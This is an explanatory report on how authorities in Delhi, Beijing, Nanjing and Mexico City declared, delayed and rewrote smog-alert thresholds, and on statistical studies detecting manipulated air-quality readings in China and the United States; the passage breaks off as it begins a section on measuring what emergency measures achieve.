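Declaring an alert early achieves little if agencies don't act on it. On 19 January 2026, with Delhi's AQI at 410, CAQM reviewed what the pollution control boards of Delhi and the neighbouring states had done under Stages III and IV. ThePrint quotes the review as finding "serious deficiencies and wide gaps in implementation", with shortfalls from 7% to 99.6% across the main required actions.

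In Delhi, inspections of large construction sites fell short by an average of 87% at both stages, and mechanical road sweeping by about 70%, according to The Quint (2026). Daily Pioneer's *CAQM flags widespread failures in GRAP implementation* reported that between 47% and 100% of public complaints were still pending.

The 87% figure measures missed inspections, so it doesn't show how many sites broke the rules. If inspectors were due at 100 sites, they reached about 13, and whether the other 87 complied is unknown. Some may have stopped work as ordered, but builders who knew a visit was unlikely had little reason to stop.

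Political pressure may not explain much of these shortfalls. Builders have a motive to keep inspectors away, but road sweeping has no obvious opponents and fell short by 70% as well. A lack of machines, staff or coordination seems a more likely cause for the sweeping. Khare pointed out that CAQM invokes the plan while more than 20 agencies have to enforce it. CAQM's review also assessed other bodies' work, not its own slowness in declaring stages.

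For the people breathing the air, the audit may matter more than the argument over declaration dates. If agencies make an eighth of the required inspections, declaring Stage III two days earlier adds only two days of inspections at that rate. Researchers need different data to estimate how much the measures reduce pollution when agencies carry them out.

### Autumn 2026

The Stage III declaration of 6 November 2026 was the clearest recent case of CAQM acting on a forecast before the city's average reached the band. It is hard to score as a success or a false alarm because, if severe air doesn't follow an early declaration, the AQI alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong or the restrictions helped.

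By then CAQM had also begun to avoid the problem by setting fixed dates for a restriction, regardless of the AQI. In its order of 30 October, the one that restricted dusty construction, it told offices in Delhi and nearby districts to have no more than half their staff present from 5 to 20 November, IANS reported. Half-staffed offices are a Stage III option in GRAP, but these dates were set in advance, around the festival of Diwali on 8 November.

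Sahbaz and colleagues had asked in May for fixed seasonal restrictions of roughly this sort, so that firms and schools could prepare. Fixed dates avoid disputes over forecasts and false alarms, but the restrictions also apply when the air is better. On 31 October, the day after CAQM issued the order, the AQI was 117.

CAQM lifted Stage III on 17 November after three days of improvement, and by 7 pm the AQI had fallen to 197, its first "moderate" reading of the month, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi air pollution* (2026). Outlook India's *Delhi AQI Stays 'Poor' At 226 As GRAP Stage II Continues* (2026) reported that Stage II was still in force on 26 November, with the AQI at 226. That reading falls within Stage I, so CAQM was keeping Stage II in force for longer than the current reading required. Stage II also costs much less to maintain than Stage III.

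### Birmingham and Paris

A court pushed Delhi to act sooner, and a court also stepped in in Birmingham, Alabama, in November 1971, when still air trapped the smoke of the city's steel mills and foundries. The county health department asked the big plants to cut back voluntarily, but they did too little. The US Environmental Protection Agency then used, for the first time, the emergency section of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which let it go to court over an imminent and substantial danger to health if state and local authorities had not acted. In the early hours of 18 November a federal judge ordered 23 companies to curb or halt production. The weather changed, and he lifted the order the next day.

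The decision was probably easier for the federal lawyers because, unlike Birmingham, they didn't depend on the mills for jobs or taxes. But people remember Birmingham because somebody used the power there, so the case doesn't show how often officials elsewhere had the same power and didn't use it.

In March 2015, during a spell of heavy particle pollution in Paris, the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, asked for alternate-day driving, under which cars with odd and even number plates take turns on the road. Only the police prefect, who answers to the national government, could order it, and the rules allowed but did not require him to do so. The environment minister, Ségolène Royal, resisted for several days. On Saturday 21 March the government agreed to start the scheme on Monday 23 March, then ended it after one day.

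The first round of France's local elections fell on the Sunday in between. The timing may be a coincidence, since the government could also say it was waiting to see whether the pollution would last, much as CAQM did in 2024. Hidalgo's position was easier in one respect, because many of the drivers who would have to leave their cars at home lived in the suburbs and couldn't vote in her election.

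## How smog thresholds were rewritten after alerts

Officials who find an alert too costly can also rewrite the rule that triggers it. Within three months of declaring their first red alerts, the highest tier in Chinese smog plans, Nanjing had raised its threshold and Beijing had announced that it would. Mexico City instead lowered its threshold three weeks after its first alert in 11 years. Comparing the old and new texts shows exactly what changed, and anyone with the air readings can work out which alerts past smog would have triggered under each version.

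### Nanjing

On 4 December 2013 Nanjing, in Jiangsu province, issued its first red alert because forecasters expected the AQI to pass 300 the next day. In February 2014 the city raised the mark to 450. Nanjing's highest AQI on record was 376, according to Wu (2014), in *Doubts linger over warning system for smog*, so the worst day the city had ever measured would no longer have called for its highest alert. (On the Chinese scale of the time, 300 meant 250 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre. The same air scores 400 in Delhi, where Stage III begins just above that.)

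Local officials said they wanted to keep pace with the province's standards. Under the old rule, Nanjing had been on red while the rest of Jiangsu was on yellow. An official from the provincial environment department also cited money and disruption, telling a newspaper that a red alert had "huge social costs", so cities couldn't use it too often.

The social cost explains why the officials chose the higher threshold, but the wish for consistency doesn't, because Jiangsu could have been just as consistent by adopting Nanjing's 300. The argument for consistency still has some merit, since smog drifts across city boundaries and a city that closes its factories alone bears the whole cost for part of the benefit. Nanjing's first rule was also unusually sensitive. Guangzhou required two days above 300 and Beijing three, and Shanghai already used 450.

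### The red alert Beijing did not declare

Beijing first lowered its red-alert threshold and later raised it. In early 2014, a red alert required a forecast AQI above 300 for three days. The March 2015 plan lowered the standards for launching alerts, according to an environmental official cited in China Daily's *New emergency smog plan for capital* (2015), and called for a red alert when heavy smog, meaning an AQI above 200, was expected to last more than three days. The schools plan of the time, Beijing Municipal Education Commission's *北京市教育委员会空气重污染应急预案*, prescribed an orange alert, the second-highest tier, for a forecast of 72 hours of heavy pollution and a red alert for anything longer.

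Two episodes in November 2015 exceeded that threshold. *Changes to Beijing's Emergency Air Pollution Response System Due Dec 15* (2016), an article in the local magazine The Beijinger, used the ministry's records to show that the AQI was above 200 for five consecutive days from 11 November and for four from 27 November. Beijing declared no red alert for either episode, and went no higher than orange in late November.

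That doesn't quite prove a breach, because the rule depended on forecasts. If forecasters expected wind on the third day, orange was the right tier. Ma (2016), in *Beijing issues first smog red alert for 2016*, is less charitable, describing local governments as tempted to "cross their fingers and wait", or to issue a lower alert and hope for a windy day. A red alert would have taken half of the city's cars off the road.

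Residents were angry, and even the state news agency Xinhua complained. On 5 December, as smog returned to Beijing, the environment ministry publicly told the city and other local governments to review their recent efforts and do better on alerts. The minister, Chen Jining, pointed out that "central leaders" were watching.

Two days later, at 6 pm on 7 December, Beijing declared its first red alert. Xinhua reported that it ran from 7 am on the 8th to noon on the 10th (Ni and Li, 2015, *北京市首次启动空气重污染红色预警*). The city imposed alternate-day driving, stopped outdoor building work and advised schools to close. A second red alert followed before the end of the year, according to *Spatio-temporal variations of PM2.5 concentrations and the evaluation of emission reduction measures* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

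Beijing declared its first red alert for the smog of 7–10 December, an episode too short to appear in The Beijinger's list of runs of four days or more. It had declared no red alert for two longer episodes in November. The rule was the same in both months, and the obvious difference is that the ministry had since intervened.

### What the new Beijing rule required

On 21 February 2016 Xinhua reported that Beijing would raise its threshold for red alerts. Accounts of the new criteria differ. China Daily's *Beijing to raise threshold for issuing air pollution 'red alerts'* (2016) listed an AQI above 500 for one day, 300 for two days or 200 for four days. That October, China Daily (2016) gave 500 for over a day or 200 for three days, and Hong Kong Free Press (2016) gave the same figures in December.

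Both are wrong about the final text, which Beijing published in November 2016 and applied from 15 December. Zhejiang Online (2016) reprinted its triggers in full. The forecast had to be above 200 for at least four days *and* above 300 for at least two, or reach 500 for one day. The city's environment bureau later quoted the same conditions from the 2018 edition, again with "and". The three-day version looks like the 2015 rule with the new 500 trigger added, and the "or" from February may be a translation error or come from an earlier draft.

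| Beijing plan | Forecast daily AQI that called for a red alert |
|---|---|
| In force in early 2014 | Above 300 for three days |
| March 2015 | Above 200 for more than three days |
| November 2016 | Above 200 for four days and above 300 for two; or 500 for one day |
| October 2023 | Above 200 for three days and above 300 for one |

It matters a good deal whether the rule says "and" or "or". An "or" would have made two days above 300 enough by themselves, giving Beijing a trigger for short, severe smog that the 2015 rule lacked. With "and", two such days count only if the air stays bad for four.

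The November text also made orange harder to reach by requiring one day above 300. As The Beijinger noticed, a forecast of four days at 299 would bring neither a red nor an orange alert. It would bring a yellow alert, two tiers below the red it would have brought under the 2015 plan.

In practice the difference was probably smaller. In the 20 months after March 2015, The Beijinger found three runs of at least four days above 200, two of which included two consecutive days above 300. Based on those readings, the new conditions would have cut qualifying episodes from three to two. The December episode that brought the first red alert would not have met the four-day condition.

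### A retreat or a common standard

The revision can look like a retreat. Beijing announced it two and a half months after the city's first red alert, and the new rules made the two highest tiers harder to reach. The November text also softened some of the responses. The city's education commission had previously announced closures for all schools, but now district officials would decide on them. Factories on the list for closure could keep running any process that didn't pollute the air.

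The other reading is that a common standard let the region act together. Beijing, the port city of Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei had used different warning systems. China Daily reported that a ministry official told the Beijing Times this had hindered their joint effort against smog. Ma adds that local leaders feared paying for an alert while their neighbours did nothing. Liu Wei, an official at Beijing's environment bureau, said the new standard would in effect tighten controls in the outlying areas. A single threshold can loosen controls in the capital and tighten them in the surrounding areas if it is higher than the capital's old one and lower than its neighbours'.

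The first results partly support that reading. Hong Kong Free Press reported that nine Hebei cities issued red alerts and 24 cities, including Beijing and Tianjin, issued orange alerts over the weekend of 2–4 December 2016. Since Beijing's smog is partly regional, stricter limits on Hebei's industry may have improved the capital's air more than a red alert in Beijing would have. However, the ministry could also have applied Beijing's lower 2015 threshold to every city, as Jiangsu could have done with Nanjing's. That would have meant more red alerts across a heavily industrial region.

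Parts of the November text were stricter than before. It banned the oldest petrol cars from the road altogether during orange and red alerts. Zhejiang Online reported that there were nearly 400,000 of these cars, which made up about 8% of the city's light petrol cars but emitted over 30% of that fleet's nitrogen oxides. The one-day trigger at 500 was also new, and Caixin Global's *Beijing Sets New Rules to Automatically Trigger 'Red' Smog Warnings* (2016) described it as a response to public criticism of how the city had handled smog.

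Beijing's next red alert is the best evidence that the rewrite was not simply a retreat. *Beijing issues red alert for severe air pollution* (2016) reports that the city declared the alert under a blue sky on 15 December 2016, the day the new text took effect. Restrictions were to start at 8 pm the following day, and forecasters expected five days of smog.

Ma credits a change outside the city's plan. After the criticism of 2015, the ministry began sending local governments "alert notes" when it expected smog, and asked them to act on the upper end of the forecast. In Delhi in November 2024, by contrast, CAQM held off because forecasters expected the air to improve. Beijing had hesitated at a low threshold and then acted a day early at a higher one, so the threshold's height was probably not its main problem.

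### Beijing's current rule

Beijing lowered the red threshold again in October 2023, and that edition appears to be its latest. According to the draft's explanatory note, the Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *《北京市空气重污染应急预案（2023年修订）》（征求意见稿）的修订说明*, 15 national ministries had set new triggers for key regions in November 2022. Red now requires three days above 200 instead of four, and one day above 300 instead of two. This is easier to reach than the 2016 threshold, but the 2015 one did not require any day above 300. A plan from the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a district of the city, cites the adopted edition and gives the same triggers.

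The orange threshold changed more. The 2018 edition required three days with an AQI above 200, but two days above 200 or three days above 150 are now enough. Beijing used the new plan within a week of its release, declaring an orange alert from 30 October 2023. Du (2023) called this a "moderate pollution period" in *Beijing issues orange alert for pollution from Oct 30 through Nov 2*. In China that label covers an AQI of 151 to 200, which would not have triggered an orange alert under the 2018 edition.

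The revision also loosened some rules. It dropped the one-day trigger at 500, so a forecast of a single day at 500 would now bring only a yellow alert. The draft also let firms with the best environmental ratings choose their own cuts, and created a "white list" to spare firms that supply essentials or belong to strategic industries. Letting the cleanest firms choose their own cuts is reasonable because it gives others a reason to clean up, but that argument does not apply to sparing strategic industries.

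By then, lowering the threshold caused little disruption because Beijing rarely reached it. The city's heavily polluted days had fallen from 58 in 2013 to three in 2022, and CGTN (2026) reports only one in 2025.

Other cities have adopted the national triggers. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment said it redrafted its plan in 2023 partly because the plan did not match them. Chongqing's 2026 plan uses the national triggers unchanged (Chongqing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *重庆市重污染天气应对预案*).

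However, the same AQI value may no longer represent the same level of pollution. China replaced its method for calculating the AQI on 1 March 2026, according to Junshan District People's Government's *关于修改《君山区重污染天气应急预案（2024年修订版）》的决定（征求意见稿）* (2026). A stricter national air standard took effect the same day. It cuts the annual PM2.5 limit from 35 to 25 micrograms per cubic metre, with full enforcement by 2031, according to Caixin Global's *China tightens air quality standards for first time in 14 years* (2026). If the new method gives the same air a higher AQI, alerts will start sooner even if the emergency plans stay the same. It could also give a lower AQI and delay alerts, and comparing the plans alone would not reveal either change.

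### Mexico City

Mexico City has been lowering its alert threshold for decades. The most important pollutant there is ozone, a gas that forms in sunlight from exhaust fumes and other emissions. A table in *Calidad del aire*, from the city's environment department (SEDEMA), gives the ozone level for a Phase I alert as 294 parts per billion (ppb) in 1990 and 155 ppb in 2016. The 2016 level equals 151 points on the Mexican air quality index, so it is easy to mistake the concentrations for index points.

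The threshold was lowered eight times and never raised. The largest cut was 62 ppb, in 2006, and most of the later cuts were 5 or 6 ppb.

Six of the eight cuts came while the city was declaring no alerts, so none of the six forced officials to take extra cars off the road in the year it was made. SEMARNAT's *Contingencias atmosféricas en periodos estacionales en la Zona Metropolitana*, the federal environment ministry's tally, lists no alerts of any kind between the winter of 2004–05 and the spring of 2016. Some accounts report 14 years without an ozone alert. That fits the tally only if the alerts in the winters of 2002–03 and 2004–05 were for particles, and the tally doesn't separate alerts by pollutant. It also doesn't show whether the years without alerts had cleaner air or whether alerts were missed.

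Mexico City declared a Phase I alert on 14 March 2016, and on 6 April it lowered the threshold again, from 175 to 150 points (185 to 155 ppb). It also abolished a milder "pre-contingency" tier. Gaceta Oficial de la Ciudad de México's *Programa para Contingencias Ambientales Atmosféricas en la Ciudad de México* (2016) set Phase II at 200 points and required officials to declare an alert within an hour of the reading, which left them little time to wait for wind to clear the air. They had to use the highest reading in the monitoring network, whereas Delhi uses a city average.

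On 2 May, soon after the threshold was lowered, ozone reached 161 points, which would not have triggered an alert under the old rule. Officials banned 40% of vehicles for the next day and ordered some industries to cut emissions by up to 40%. *Mexico City bans 40% of cars again over air pollution* (2016) gives the old threshold as 190 points, but the city's documents give it as 175.

From spring to autumn 2016 there were nine alerts, lasting 20 days in all. SEMARNAT warns against comparing these figures with those from earlier years, because the lower threshold triggers more alerts at the same pollution levels. Its inspectors recorded 595 firms that cut operations and 10 that broke their reduction plans. Five other firms had refused to let inspectors in during the March alert.

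The city updated the programme four times in 2016. By 27 December it included a forecast stage, for days when officials expected ozone to pass 150 points the next day. The ozone threshold was still in place in 2017, the year that White, Gelfand and colleagues (2018) studied in *Pollution State Modeling for Mexico City*. They note that it was 1.6 times Mexico's legal limit for hourly ozone, and that the threshold for coarser particles was almost three times the legal limit. In their model, the city breached the national standards nearly every day, but the risk of an emergency was confined to a few periods, even after eight cuts to the alert threshold.

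### Learning or erosion

The tests for telling learning from erosion give different answers for the three cities.

| Test | Nanjing, 2014 | Beijing, 2016 | Mexico City, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Two months after the first red alert | Announced two and a half months after the first red alert | Three weeks after the first alert in 11 years |
| Direction | Looser | Looser in Beijing, reportedly tighter around it | Tighter, after seven earlier cuts |
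| Who decided | City government | City government, following a ministry standard | City and regional authorities |
| Reasons | Match the province; social cost | Joint action across the region | Protect health; a planned update |
| Replacement | None reported | One-day trigger at 500; wider car bans | Lower threshold, but no pre-contingency tier |

The timing of a change is nearly useless for judging whether political pressure weakened a rule. All three cities changed their rule, or announced a change, soon after an expensive alert, and one of them made it stricter. In Mexico City in 2016, officials may well have had more to fear from missing a real danger than from a false alarm.

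Nanjing comes closest to erosion. Its officials could have foreseen both the mismatch with the province and the social disruption when they wrote the first rule, and they set the new threshold above any pollution level the city had recorded. Beijing is a mixed case. The regional mismatch was not new in 2016 either, but the ministry had just watched cities hesitate, and the drafters of March 2015 didn't have that evidence. Mexico City looks most like learning, partly because its 2011–2020 air quality programme had already called for an update of the alert plan. The March episode seems to have affected when the update came.

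This evidence doesn't prove why officials changed the thresholds. They could have written the November 2016 text to make Hebei's factories close along with Beijing's, or to reduce complaints from drivers. Their public explanations don't help much, because officials rarely admit that a rule has become inconvenient, although the provincial official who spoke of Nanjing's social costs was unusually frank. Drafts, minutes and letters from the affected firms would be better evidence.

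Researchers can compare old and new alert rules without judging why they were changed, by applying both to past air quality readings and seeing which episodes would have counted under each. This works only if the readings were reported honestly, and there is reason to doubt those from some Chinese cities.

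## Statistical tests for manipulated air quality readings

Economists have found several ways to look for manipulated pollution readings without direct evidence of tampering. Nearly all of their tests examine compliance figures, which determine whether a city or county has met an official target, rather than the readings that trigger smog alerts. The same agencies often produce both, so an agency that manipulates one could probably manipulate the other. But a yearly target gives officials a small incentive to lower the readings slightly on many ordinary days, while an emergency threshold gives them a large incentive on a few very polluted days.

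### Too many days just below 100

From 2000, large Chinese cities had to publish a daily air pollution index, a forerunner of the AQI, and a day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day". In its yearly ranking of cities between 2006 and 2010, the central government gave up to 20 points for air quality. A city got no points if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days, all 20 if at least 85% were, and a proportional score in between. Within that range, lowering a day's reading from 101 to 100 gained a city about a tenth of a point. The ranking could affect a mayor's promotion.

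A cut-off like this invites officials to shave a 102 down to a 99. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for the resulting surplus of days just below the line in ten years of confidential daily data. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused 74% of the days that missed the blue-sky mark. For each city they sorted the daily concentrations into narrow bins, fitted a smooth curve to the bins on each side of the cut-off, and compared the heights of the two curves where they met it:

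$$\theta = \ln f^{+} - \ln f^{-}$$

Here *f*⁺ is the height just above the cut-off and *f*⁻ is the height just below it. With honest data, θ should be close to zero. A θ of −0.69 would mean half as many days just above the cut-off as just below it.

The break was negative and statistically significant in 61 cities, 55% of those tested. Chance alone would have produced five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. Ghanem and Zhang found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. These pollutants rarely decided whether a day counted, so officials had little reason to manipulate their readings.

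An earlier study of 37 cities, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, had also found a break at 100, but in the published index. The index is less reliable for this test because it is calculated from pollutant concentrations using straight lines with different slopes, and a change of slope can create a break even in unmanipulated data. For sulphur dioxide, unmanipulated index values would be about three times as dense just above 100 as just below.

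Cities could also stay under the cutoff of 100 legitimately, by closing factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang reply that this would produce more days somewhere below 100, but not a sharp break at 100, because no city controls its air that precisely. The reply is convincing, but a sharp break doesn't show how officials produced it. A daily particle average needed only 12 hours of data, so a city could have discarded its dirtiest hours as equipment faults without inventing any readings.

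The test also misses manipulation that leaves no abrupt break in the data, such as subtracting the same amount every day or moving the monitors. Dialogue Earth reports that Beijing shut its two most polluted stations in 2006 and began monitoring far outside the centre in 2008. Without those changes, the city would have reported about 71 fewer blue-sky days in 2010. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year, or 11 to 47 days for a city reporting 280. Beijing may therefore have gained more blue-sky days from its choice of monitoring sites than from altering readings.

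### Monitors that stop recording on alert days

In the United States, state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether their own counties meet federal limits. A monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its required samples in each three-month period, and the EPA ignores the missing days. An agency that skipped the worst days would report cleaner air than people breathed.

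*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013 officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. The firehouse monitor recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The monitor stopped recording three days before the lanes closed, so if somebody switched it off because of the traffic, they must have known about the closure in advance.

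Because one gap proves little, Mu and colleagues looked for a pattern across Jersey City's 21 pollution alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. Local agencies issue these public alerts based on their own forecasts, so the dates show when officials expected bad air. For each episode, the researchers compared the share of days with data in the week centred on the alert with the share on days 11 to 30 before and after it. The monitor normally recorded on 88% of days, but the share fell by 10 percentage points in alert weeks and by 29 points, or 33%, on the alert day itself.

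With 21 alerts, a fall of 29 points amounts to about six extra missing days, too few for a standard significance test. Mu and colleagues instead repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time using 21 random dates well away from the real alerts. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced a gap as large as the real one in either direction.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Even if every monitor were honest, about 68 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% level, but about 159 (11.7%) did. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts, whereas chance should produce just as many that recorded more.

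To decide which individual monitors to suspect, they also used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false suspects on a list. It ranks the monitors by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by luck, and finds the longest list of *k* monitors for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{1359}$$

For a list of 100 monitors, the hundredth *p*-value must be below about 0.0037. The Jersey City monitor, the most famous suspected case, has a *p*-value of 0.014. It could qualify only if the list had at least 381 monitors, but only about 159 had *p*-values below even 0.05, so it would not make the stricter list. This doesn't rule out manipulation there, since the researchers had a reason to test that monitor before they looked at the others. But the evidence against any one monitor is much weaker than the evidence that some are being switched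 off at convenient times.

The monitors that are suspicious at the looser 5% significance level also cluster geographically, with 60% of them in fourteen metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors were suspicious, when about four would be expected by chance. Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few suspicious ones. Monitors in counties that violated federal limits were 56% more likely to be suspicious.

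The missing readings could still have innocent causes. EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before a bad spell. That could explain gaps before an alert, but a serviced monitor should be working on the alert day, when Jersey City's record was least complete. Weather seems an unlikely cause, because models trained on temperature, wind and rain couldn't predict which days would be missing. Shared bad habits are harder to rule out, because if one short-staffed agency services all of a city's monitors, its habits would produce a cluster without anyone intending to hide pollution.

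The agencies still issued the alerts in all these cases, including in Jersey City. The missing readings were the ones that counted towards federal limits, so the gaps are evidence about compliance figures rather than alerts.

### Cleaner air one day in six

Many American particle monitors run only every sixth day because staff have to collect the filters by hand. The EPA publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite measurements of haze to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Nothing in the weather or the working week repeats every six days, so average pollution should be the same on both. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit.

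Zou's checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the gap. It did not appear around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no standard to meet. Where a site closed, the gap disappeared, although the sampling calendar continued.

The air really was cleaner on the monitored days, so the readings were accurate but unrepresentative, and nobody had to falsify them. The satellite can't identify who was responsible, because it records each 10-kilometre-wide square only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and can shift production by a day.

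Local governments may have helped lower readings on monitored days. Zou examined 6,232 public air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, and found them about 10% more likely on those days. He estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of the warnings. This is the most direct link between compliance figures and emergency warnings in any of these studies. Unexpectedly, officials seem to have used the warnings to improve the readings. Residents with asthma were therefore slightly less likely to be warned about bad air on unmonitored days.

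More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. The extra cost is modest. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling.

### Chinese stations and US embassies

From 2012, stations in China began sending hourly readings straight to the environment ministry, bypassing city officials. In 2013 the government dropped the blue-sky count and instead judged cities on how far they cut their average particle levels. Two early studies suggested that manipulation had largely stopped. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, suspected that it had changed form, because a city trying to lower its average gains most by understating its worst hours.

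They compared readings from government stations with those from US monitors at the embassy in Beijing and consulates in four other cities, from January 2015 to June 2017. The US readings could run a little higher for innocent reasons, such as a location in the city centre, so the researchers first estimated the normal relation between the two sets. They then looked for hours that departed from it significantly at the 1% level. They found 1,390 such departures in 101,245 hours, when about 1,012 would be expected by chance. In 68% of the departures, the government figure was too low. Shanghai, which had also passed Ghanem and Zhang's test, had no excess of departures.

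The method did well on cases where the answer was known or could be presumed. Five pairs of neighbouring stations in Taiwan showed no excess of departures. In Xinyu and Xinyang, the heads of the environmental bureaus had hired people to stuff cotton yarn into sensors and spray them with mist. The method flagged the months in which the ministry had caught this tampering and no later ones. It also flagged several earlier periods, which Turiel and Kaufmann take as a sign of earlier tampering.

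Their third result is weaker than it looks. Departures in which the government figure was too low were more common when the embassy reading was high. They interpret this as officials hiding the worst hours. But the embassy reading is unexpectedly high in any such departure, so a random spike at the embassy's monitor would produce the same correlation. The correlation also appears in Shanghai, which had no excess of departures to explain.

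The excess is also small, about 0.4% of the total (378 hours). Turiel and Kaufmann accept that China's air had improved, because the embassy monitors showed particle levels falling by more than 25% between 2013 and 2017.

### What happened when China hired outside monitors

People still tampered with the air entering automatic stations. In Xi'an, officials put cotton or gauze in the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low to be believable. In 2016 the ministry therefore transferred nearly 1,500 stations from city governments to six private firms. The ministry chose the firms by tender, paid them itself, and spread each firm's cities over several provinces so that the firm would be less likely to grow close to local officials.

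In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found a gap in this arrangement. Cities couldn't pay the firms for running the national stations, but they could buy other services from them, such as monitoring in industrial zones. The researchers compared each city's purchases from its own monitoring firm with its purchases from the other five. After the handover, a city's chance of contracting with its own firm in any quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, when senior promotions are decided. Cities with older secretaries, who had little prospect of promotion, showed no such change.

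Once a city had signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates for the same places didn't change significantly. Penalties for air pollution also fell for factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for noise and water pollution didn't shift in this way.

Fisman and colleagues have no direct evidence that a firm altered a reading. Cities also chose when to sign the contracts, so the timing was not random, although reported pollution showed no drift beforehand. The satellite comparison is probably the weakest evidence, because the satellite estimates follow the ground readings only loosely and could miss a real improvement of a few percent. However, an innocent explanation would have to account separately for the contracts, the readings, the penalties and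 the age cut-off, while a quiet exchange of favours would explain all four.

The reform may still have been worthwhile. Pollution fell on both measures around the time the reform began, and manipulating readings is harder for a city that has to buy a firm's cooperation than for one that runs the station itself. Fisman and colleagues suggest barring firms from selling to the cities they monitor, but admit that this might put off bidders.

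### From compliance figures to emergency alerts

None of these studies tests whether officials altered readings to avoid an alert. Ghanem and Zhang's method would be hard to apply here because it needs many days with readings close to the threshold. They had up to ten years of daily readings for each city, and their cut-off fell in the middle of the normal range. Delhi had only 29 days above 400 over two recent winters, far too few to reveal a shortage of readings just above that level.

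The evidence also conflicts on whether officials would risk manipulating readings during a smog emergency. Ghanem and Zhang compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious readings were more likely on days with good visibility, when residents couldn't easily tell that a figure was wrong. In an emergency, visibility is poor and a false figure is easier to notice. Turiel and Kaufmann suggest that officials understate the worst hours, but cities had a different target to meet by the period they studied, and this is the least secure part of their evidence.

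The effect of a false reading depends on the alert rule. At the worst hours in Turiel and Kaufmann's data, government stations read at most about 304 micrograms below the embassy's monitor. One such hour would lower a 24-hour average by about 13 micrograms, which would rarely prevent an alert. Mexico City's ozone rule uses the highest reading in the network, so blocking a single station could prevent an alert if the others were below the threshold. Beijing's red alert depends on a forecast, so a false reading might make no difference.

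The tests give good reason to distrust some agencies' figures, but they don't show that false readings caused the late and missing smog alerts in Delhi or Beijing. In the best-documented cases, the official figures were already above the threshold while officials waited.

### Making missing data expensive

The US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, removes the incentive to switch off a monitor. Each plant must measure its emissions continuously and hold allowances to cover them. Missing hours are ignored for outdoor air, but if a plant's monitor captures less than 90% of the hours, the programme fills the missing ones with the highest value from the previous 720 hours, according to Mu and colleagues. A plant that usually emits one tonne an hour, but reached two tonnes at some point in the past month, would need two tonnes of allowances for every missing hour,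 so switching off the monitor would cost it more than reporting honestly.

Compliance has been almost perfect. The missing-data rule probably contributed, but the plants also had continuous monitors and could trade allowances, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

For outdoor air, Mu and colleagues propose a milder approach, filling each gap with an average of readings from monitors within 20 miles, weighted towards the nearest. For fine particles, these estimates explained 81% of the variation in actual readings, but only 39% of the missing readings had monitors close enough to estimate them. Filling gaps this way would remove most of the gain from skipping a bad day without adding a penalty.

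An emergency trigger needs a rule between the two. If Delhi filled every gap with the worst reading of the past month, a power cut in January could close building sites across the region, and officials would soon ignore the rule. It would be safer to use the highest reading from a working station nearby and to place any penalty on the agency that let its monitor fail. Whoever runs the measurement should not be better off without a result, a principle that would also suit skipped or half-hearted tests of AI models.

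## What the emergency measures achieve when they are applied

A late, missing or falsified alert does harm only if a timely and accurate one would have reduced pollution or people's exposure to it. The size of that benefit also affects whether officials hold to a threshold. In the earlier model, an official lost 10 by acting and averted harm worth 40. If the measures averted harm worth only 10, the official would gain nothing by acting, even when the danger was certain.

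A real benefit can also be hard to see. By the evening of 13 November 2019, Delhi had stopped construction, put cars on alternate days and ordered schools to close, but particle levels were still climbing. Joshi quoted an official as saying, "We are doing everything we can, but who can control the weather?" The air might have been worse without the restrictions, but researchers have to estimate this because monitors can't measure what pollution would have been.

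### Fifty-seven cities in northern China

It is hard to compare a city under a smog alert with one that has none, because smog covers whole regions, neighbouring cities often call alerts together, and cleaner air drifts. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) addresses this problem for a single orange alert, which Beijing issued on 17 November 2016. The alert applied to the city's core, which had 20 monitoring stations. Another 14 stations were in the suburbs, close enough for the alert to affect their air too, so comparing the core with the suburbs could understate the benefit.

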